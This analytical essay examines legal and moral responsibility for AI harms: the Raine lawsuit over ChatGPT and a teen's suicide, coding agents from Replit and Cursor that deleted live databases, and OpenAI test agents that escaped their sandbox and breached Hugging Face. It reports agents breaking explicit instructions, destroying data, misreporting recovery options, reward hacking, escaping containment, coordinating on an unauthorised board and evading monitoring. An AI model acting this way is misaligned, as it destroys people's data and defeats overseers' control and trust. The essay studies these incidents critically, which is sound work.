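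The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection does not hold for parental controls, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It is stronger for sycophancy and the refusal rule, which are central to the Raines' case and concern what the chatbot should say. Goldman also argued that a court could not call an app defective for lacking age checks, because the government could not constitutionally require them. That argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

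Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but the Free Speech Center reports that she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, criticises her analysis as cursory. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and the real question is who the speaker is. He is probably right, but this would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because the law can punish some speech of this kind. California, for example, makes it a crime to deliberately encourage someone's suicide. The requirement that the encouragement be deliberate is hard to apply here, because no person chose what ChatGPT wrote to Adam.

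The parties in *Garcia* later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind the California judge hearing Adam's case.

### Whether the suicide breaks the chain

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

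The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI as also arguing that Adam's "unforeseeable" or "improper" use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, at least in part. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

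Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or prison does, or when the defendant's conduct caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Some courts also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI can hardly argue that it could not foresee suicidal users, since its written rules had covered them since 2022. It has a better argument that it owed Adam a lesser duty than a hospital owes a patient.

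The Raines have to show that the chatbot's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, which it could have been even if his history already put him at risk. The Miami judge let a jury decide a similar question about Autopilot. But a suicide has many more possible causes than a missed stop sign, and no simulation can show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard worked many times and that the software repeatedly detected a risk while the conversations continued. How to interpret each referral depends largely on the messages around it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the Raines had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

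If a jury finds that both ChatGPT's design and Adam's misuse contributed to his death, it may have to divide the fault by percentage between OpenAI and Adam, who was 16 when he died. The Miami jury divided fault this way between Tesla and McGee.

### The coordinated cases and the nine states

Other families and users sued in November 2025, including Allan Brooks, an Ontario man who says ChatGPT induced delusions in him although he had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), combined 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge took charge. OpenAI had supported combining the cases and the Raines had opposed it. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership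 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now a defendant too. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a trial date or a ruling on whether the claims are legally sound.

A federal court may answer some of the legal questions first. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, 2026). In Florida, the widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow is also contesting a free-speech defence, so the Florida court may have to decide the question Conway left open.

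The State of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify deception as the main charge. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

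The states have chosen a claim that is easier to prove than the Raines'. To prove deception, a state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, and usually does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Cruise's regulators had a similar advantage when they penalised the company for its reports instead of its driving.

### Dependence and manipulation

The plaintiffs' lawyers blame dependence on a combination of features: memory for intimate details, expressions of empathy, agreement with the user's feelings, and availability at any hour. None of these is obviously wrong alone, and a lonely person may benefit from all of them. Dependence becomes harmful when the chatbot replaces people who could help. The Raines say that Adam's daily use rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025. The increase fits their account, but he may also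 have used ChatGPT more because he was getting worse.

People usually think of a manipulator as someone who intends to bypass another person's judgement. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system cannot bear the blame for manipulation. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended it, so there seems to be a responsibility gap. If users reward agreement and training reinforces what they reward, a model can learn to say what keeps a troubled person talking without anyone having planned it.

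But the gap is smaller than it looks. OpenAI controlled the reward signals, the written rules and the decision to launch. Its staff had discussed sycophancy before the April update, and Burton and colleagues hold people responsible for ignorance that they should have corrected. So OpenAI is responsible for the dependence its product encouraged, even if it did not intend it. The Raines and the states make a stronger accusation, that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to create emotional attachment so that people would use it more, which would make the company a manipulator. OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention.

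OpenAI owed more to Adam than to an adult. In an October 2025 post that the Raines reproduce, Altman defended looser restrictions with the principle "treat adult users like adults". That principle does not justify leaving a 16-year-old in crisis to his own choices. Minors have less control over their impulses and know less about what they are using, so they bear less responsibility and the company bears more. The argument from the terms of use may have some value in court, but it is morally weak because it relies on a suicidal child protecting himself by obeying a contract. In testimony to the US Senate, Megan Garcia (2025) raised the further concern that a chatbot's memory can capture a psychiatric profile of a child.

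The interests of other users count too. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and some of them must tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone else. Altman wrote that the restrictions introduced after Adam's death had made it "less useful/enjoyable" to many people with no mental health problems. A loss of enjoyment is a poor reason to risk a child's life. A better reason to be cautious about restrictions is that a blunt refusal could harm other people in distress, who might feel rejected again. Nobody has published a count of the people ChatGPT has helped through a crisis or of those it has harmed, so neither side can show whether it has helped more people than it has harmed. Protections that apply only to minors, or only in a crisis, avoid much of this conflict.

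### The remedies so far

| Remedy | Date | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the earlier GPT-4o, with sycophancy tests planned for future launches | April and May 2025 | The faulty update was withdrawn; no results from the new tests |
| Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems in distress | September 2025 | "Encouraging engagement", without figures |
| New training on signs of distress | October 2025 | 65 to 80 per cent fewer inadequate responses |
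| Age checks | Fuller version promised for December 2025 | None |
| Summaries of earlier warning signs | May 2026 | Safe responses up 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases |
| Trusted contact whom OpenAI can notify, for adults | May 2026 | None |
| Damages | None awarded | None |

The engineering account led to the new training and the summaries. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the training, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The summaries address risks that become clear only over time, the weakness OpenAI described in August 2025.

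All these figures come from OpenAI, which also defined what counts as a good response. A RAND Corporation study from before the changes, which Fortune (2025) covered on the day the Raines sued, provides an outside baseline. It found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude responded inconsistently to prompts that were less extreme but could still lead to harm. Repeating that study on the newer models would be a better test than OpenAI's percentages, which do not show how many people still receive a dangerous reply. If one in a million of the 900 million weekly users had received such a reply each week, a cut of 65 to 80 per cent would reduce the number from 900 people to between 180 and 315.

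Parental controls and age checks match the Raines' legal claims and the moral argument about minors more closely. The timing suggests that the suit sped up the release of the controls, although OpenAI said that its work on distress was already under way. The controls help only if parents know about them and turn them on, and a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot or use another one. Age checks also require adults to give up some privacy.

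The test of the summaries also bears on the design-defect claim. OpenAI found that everyday conversations were about as good with the summaries as without, and that users had no meaningful preference. If that is right, at least one safeguard has almost no downside for ordinary users. To use this in court, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI could have built something similar by April 2025, a year before it did.

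## Coding agents that deleted company databases

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, for example to run code, with little or no human approval of each step. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Nine months later an agent from Cursor, which also makes programming tools, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Unlike in the Raine case, nobody disputes that the AI systems did the damage, because the agents issued the commands that wiped the data. People disagree about who gave the agents the power to do this.

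| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Replit's own | Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Task | Building an app, during a freeze on changes | Routine work in a test environment |
| Trigger | Database queries returned nothing | A login credential did not match |
| Access to live data | Direct, because testing and live use shared one database | Through a token in an unrelated file |
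| Instructions | Eleven warnings in capital letters | Written rules against destructive commands |
| Backups | A working rollback, which the agent said did not exist | Copies on the deleted disk, and others offsite that the customer could not see |
| Recovery | By the customer | By the hosting company, two days later |

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app on Replit. He was vibe coding, which means he described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent did the programming. By SaaStr's account, the app's database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, but Lemkin had assumed there were two.

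He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so his warnings were only text for the model to read. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that normally updates a database's structure, and the records disappeared. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran the command without permission "because I panicked".

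The agent then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried one anyway and got the data back. Rollbacks covered database changes, according to Replit's description of the feature, which The Stack quoted. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Missing information is the simpler explanation, and Replit could fix that.

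Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he promised a refund and a postmortem, and said his staff had started work on a fix over the weekend. Replit separated test databases from live ones, made restoring easier, gave the agent the documentation it had lacked and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's current documentation confirms that the published app uses a production database while the editor keeps using a development one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

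### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the later incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the day after it happened. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working in staging, a test environment that PocketOS kept separate from the production system its customers used. When the agent found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

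To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it also worked for every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system deleted the production database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS relied on were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

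On Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars that the offices had no record of. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, though it later did. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out.

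Railway had kept separate offsite copies of the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, explains that the agent's request also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Most of the harm therefore came from the two days when nobody used the offsite copies, and a quick answer from Railway would have spared the rental firms most of Saturday's disruption. Lemkin had nearly given up on recoverable data for a similar reason.

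Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, and Railway for its tokens with unlimited permissions, its unprotected delete command and its backups. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an outdated part of Railway's system. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

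Crane was nearly right that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. These limits restrict where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions limits on what a token can do only for third-party apps that users log in to. So even a narrower token, created to manage the production system's web addresses, could probably have deleted the production volume.

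Crane also emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which need not match what caused the action. The Replit agent's confession was wrong about the rollback and referred to "months of work" on an app that was nine days old. The token and the request to Railway are much better evidence. They are consistent with one line of the confession, in which the agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. In Leveson's terms, the agent had a wrong model of the process it was controlling.

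### Why the Replit fixes did not protect PocketOS

Replit's main remedy was to separate test databases from live ones. PocketOS already had separate environments, but the token let the agent cross from one to the other, so a company that copied Replit's fix would still have been exposed. The general lesson was that an agent should not be able to reach any credential that can destroy live data, but Replit was repairing its own product and had no particular reason to work that out for others. No one did what the National Transportation Safety Board did after the Tempe crash, when it addressed recommendations to regulators as well as to Uber.

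Railway had a much closer warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost*, on the company's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost their production data. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. The 48-hour period to undo a deletion applied only to deletions made on the website's dashboard. The employee treated this as documented behaviour, and the forum software later marked the thread as solved.

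That post does not mention an agent. A person could make the same mistake with the same command, so the missing delay was a hazard for human users too. The agent's own contribution was to search unrelated files for a token, which a human colleague would probably have hesitated to do. The employee's answer gave this customer no hope of recovery, which is hard to reconcile with Railway's later statement that it keeps offsite backups for every customer.

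| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | In place, and failed | In place, and failed |
| Separate test and live databases | Would have prevented it | In place, and failed |
| 48-hour delay before a volume disappears | Little use, since the agent changed the contents of a database | Would have made it easy to undo |
| Confirmation that only a human can give | Would have prevented it if the human read the request | Would have prevented it if the human read the request |
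| No credentials within the agent's reach that can destroy live data | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

Only the last two would have stopped both deletions, and the last, withholding the credential, is better. Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or an email. But somebody who approves dozens of an agent's requests a day will start to approve them without reading, just as Uber's safety driver stopped watching a road where nothing had gone wrong. Withholding the credential does not depend on anyone's attention, but it means a person has to make every risky change to the live system. Lemkin, who was trying to build an app without a developer, used an agent largely to avoid that work.

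Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that deletions by software would now be reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on the dashboard. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), an exchange from August, a customer who wanted to delete a volume learned that nobody could shorten the wait before permanent deletion. Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files that will not run for an AI agent.

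Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward". A delay on deleting volumes does prevent the immediate loss of a volume, but it doesn't stop an agent that can log in to a database from erasing the records inside it.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake

If a rental firm sued PocketOS over its lost Saturday, PocketOS might want to argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity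 responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but California has since put a similar rule into a statute. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a state law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, altered or used an AI system from blaming the AI in their defence. A defendant can still blame another company, so PocketOS could blame Railway and Cursor, and they could blame PocketOS for where it kept the token.

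The rental firm would still need a legal claim. The lawyers expect courts to borrow from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, and to ask whether the business that deployed the agent had authorised its conduct. Crane had authorised a task in staging and forbidden destructive commands. Those limits might not matter if the agent were a human employee, because an employer can be liable even for an employee who disobeys instructions while doing the job. But software cannot commit a tort, as Burton and colleagues pointed out, so the firm would have to show that PocketOS was itself careless or broke its contract. As evidence, it could cite Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS's apparent failure to keep a recent copy anywhere else.

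The suppliers' contracts would limit PocketOS's own claims against them. Software suppliers commonly provide the product "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap what they owe at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, whatever the data was worth. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that software companies claimed all the rights of ownership while disclaiming the liability that usually comes with it.

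Lawyers quoted by PYMNTS say such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that in practice designed or controlled the agent. The terms would not bind the rental firms either, which had no contract with Cursor or Railway. But common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property. The victims in Tempe, Key Largo and San Francisco could sue over physical injuries, but a rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings may have no good claim against anyone except PocketOS, the smallest company involved.

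A regulator does not need a contract or an injury to act. On 25 September 2026, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his argument that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

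Both agents broke explicit instructions, so Ferguson's generalisation does not fit either deletion. Brinsa notes that the PocketOS agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had. This still supports Ferguson's conclusion, because people chose the model, connected it to their systems and left the token where it could find it. They remain just as responsible for those choices even though the agent ignored its rules.

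Ferguson would not hold every toolmaker liable. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. On the same day he backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Under this approach, what a company advertises matters most. Replit's website billed it as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, a claim that is probably too vague to prove false. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy a production environment. A regulator could test that claim, although "can" does not promise that the guardrails always will.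 This is Ferguson's own approach to enforcement, and no new rule or court decision backs it.

### Too few people to blame, or too many

Two older arguments predict that nobody will properly answer for a case like this. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
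2. A machine that learns acts on what it has learned, which neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Nissenbaum's argument concerns organisations. She took up the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson had described in government, and applied it to computing:

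1. We usually hold someone accountable by finding a person whose faulty act caused the harm.
2. Many people in several organisations build a computer system, and often no single person's act was both faulty and enough to cause the harm.
3. So people who did contribute escape being called to account, unless somebody has settled in advance who must answer.

Matthias's second premise is true of the agent's actions at PocketOS. Nobody at Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS could have predicted that the agent would respond to a mismatched credential by searching for a token and deleting a disk. But controlling the outcome did not require predicting the action. Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere. The type of harm was also foreseeable. Replit's case had been in the news, and Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December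 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. So there was no responsibility gap here, though one could arise if an agent defeated precautions that everyone had good reason to trust.

Nissenbaum's argument works better, at least as a description of how the companies behaved. Crane pointed to Cursor and Railway, Cooper pointed to the customer's AI and its token, and the two companies that supplied the agent had apparently said nothing. Yet the public record shows what each company contributed. Only what individuals inside the companies did is hidden, since nobody has said who at Railway decided that the dashboard needed a 48-hour delay and the command did not.

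A more recent reply is that such cases have too many responsible parties. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener proposes "strict moral answerability", under which a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. We would think the driver callous if he said it had nothing to do with him. He deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

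Kiener's explanation is that when someone fails to achieve what an obligation was for, the obligation still gives them a reason to do the next best thing. After a harm, that includes answering to the people who suffered it. They have this obligation even if others also contributed to the harm. In one of his examples, an engineer's software speeds up a car when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner are each answerable for all of it. How much each contributed may affect how strongly they are obliged to answer, but not whether they are obliged to. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern's scores for causal responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent.

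Applied to PocketOS, this gives four answerable parties, or at least three.

| Party | Contribution | Source of the obligation | Public answer by the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token within the agent's reach | It ran its customers' bookings | Crane's detailed account |
| Railway | Deleted production data at once, on one request | It stored the data | A technical explanation and fixes |
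| Cursor | Its guardrails did not stop the request | It advertised protection against such actions | None reported |
| Anthropic | Its model chose the deletion | Debatable | None reported |

The theory is attractive here because a rental firm can ask all four what happened without first proving that any of them was careless. Under this theory, Cursor's silence is a failing even if its product worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

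Many philosophers would deny that the lorry driver is answerable for the accident. On the usual view, which Kiener attributes to David Shoemaker among others, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Porter and colleagues also require that the person could have foreseen the outcome. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, only what he considers the best explanation of what we expect from the driver. The explanation is fairly good, but we might expect the driver to show regret and kindness without thinking that the parents have a right to demand answers from him.

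The disagreement matters less for PocketOS than it seems to, since a deletion like this was foreseeable and at least PocketOS and Railway could easily have prevented it. Anthropic is harder to place in the table, because people disagree about whether a company that supplies a general-purpose model has an obligation to protect its customers' customers from losing a database. Strict answerability assumes that this question is already settled. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsible parties is difficult to handle in practice. Four companies can each give a true but partial answer, and the rental firm still has to work out which of them should pay for its losses that Saturday.

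## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test, unlike PocketOS and Jason Lemkin, who had chosen to use the agents that deleted their data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

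Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff decided how to train them, what to test them on and how closely to watch them. OpenAI, its critics and the State of California therefore disagree about how much it matters that nobody ordered the attack.

### Rewards for cheating and tasks without solutions

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to measure what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the public version needs. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

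In its postmortem of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced the agents' conduct partly to the research model's training. In reinforcement learning, an agent can sometimes score highly by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed systems outside their task, and some earned rewards for it. One agent, whose task was to recreate a software package, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. It first questioned whether this was allowed, but went ahead and received a high reward.

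OpenAI says only that such rewards "may have contributed" to the break-in. This caution is justified, because a rise in cheating during training does not establish how much that cheating influenced the finished model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has suggested testing this by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's postmortem reports no such experiment.

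The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board to share what they found, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. If difficulty had made no difference, the figure would have been about 22 per cent. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they went on.

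Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most of them already had the answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Like the PocketOS agent, they misunderstood the process they were dealing with. Hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack, because the agents were trying to fool whatever was judging them.

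### Missing monitors and missed warnings

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

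The tests also lacked the instructions and software controls that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI later found that adding them to ExploitGym could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a reduction of that size might still have left a few attacking. One agent's discovery had drawn in hundreds of others.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert that staff received two weeks before the attack.

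| Date | Sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags activity that staff trace to agents on a message board | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage | Security staff repair and rebuild the affected service, and the tests resume |
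| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and connects them to Hugging Face a day later |

This account goes higher up Leveson's three levels than OpenAI's postmortem on sycophancy did, because it covers how the company passed warnings along as well as what was wrong with the model. It does not explain why nobody had extended the monitors to a test of hacking ability, or why the staff on duty on 27 June thought it safe to continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's accompanying technical report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from the agents and none from employees. The postmortem itself quotes the agents at length, so the criticism applies mainly to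 the lack of reasoning from employees. That reasoning would be useful to other companies, whose staff will have to make the same decision about an ambiguous alert. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

OpenAI promised, or had already begun, these changes:

- more isolated test environments, with tighter limits on internet access and continual simulated attacks on them
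- chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model at the time, or more so, use tools
- automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous
- for the most severe alerts, a pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false
- clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it
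- training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping
- training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

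The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these because it changes what happens when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. Uber's software carried on for a second while it checked for a false alarm. OpenAI's staff must now stop the test unless they can show that the alarm is false, which is closer to Koopman's rule that a robotaxi stays put after a collision. The alarm on 27 June was real, so the new rule would have required staff to stop the test if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe. Software that can delete a company's database in nine seconds could still do a lot of damage in half an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut a test down without waiting for staff.

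Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes new training, which suggests that the company agrees.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report was more than twice as long as OpenAI's technical report. They state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

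A month earlier METR had set out what a thorough investigation of a serious incident would require. It got much less:

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, and a much fuller dataset only near the end |
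| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Incidents during training excluded |
| An assessment of whether the planned remedies would work | Remedies excluded |

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but object that the company whose models escaped chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the models involved. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

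The investigators still improved on OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents were after the answers. But their work did not cover the training or the remedies, where OpenAI's explanation most needs checking. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that rewards for cheating shaped the research model, or that the new safeguards would have contained it. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board could ask about Uber's safety culture without Uber's permission. Cotra argued after the OpenAI investigation that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to let investigators in.

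### From letters to lawsuits

The states first asked OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a coalition of attorneys general told the company that it might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Some states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena the week of the postmortem, and California opened a formal investigation in August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the state's own subpoena at the end of September.

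Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward, but a criminal case would be difficult. American law on computer intrusion generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, and the agents cannot be defendants.

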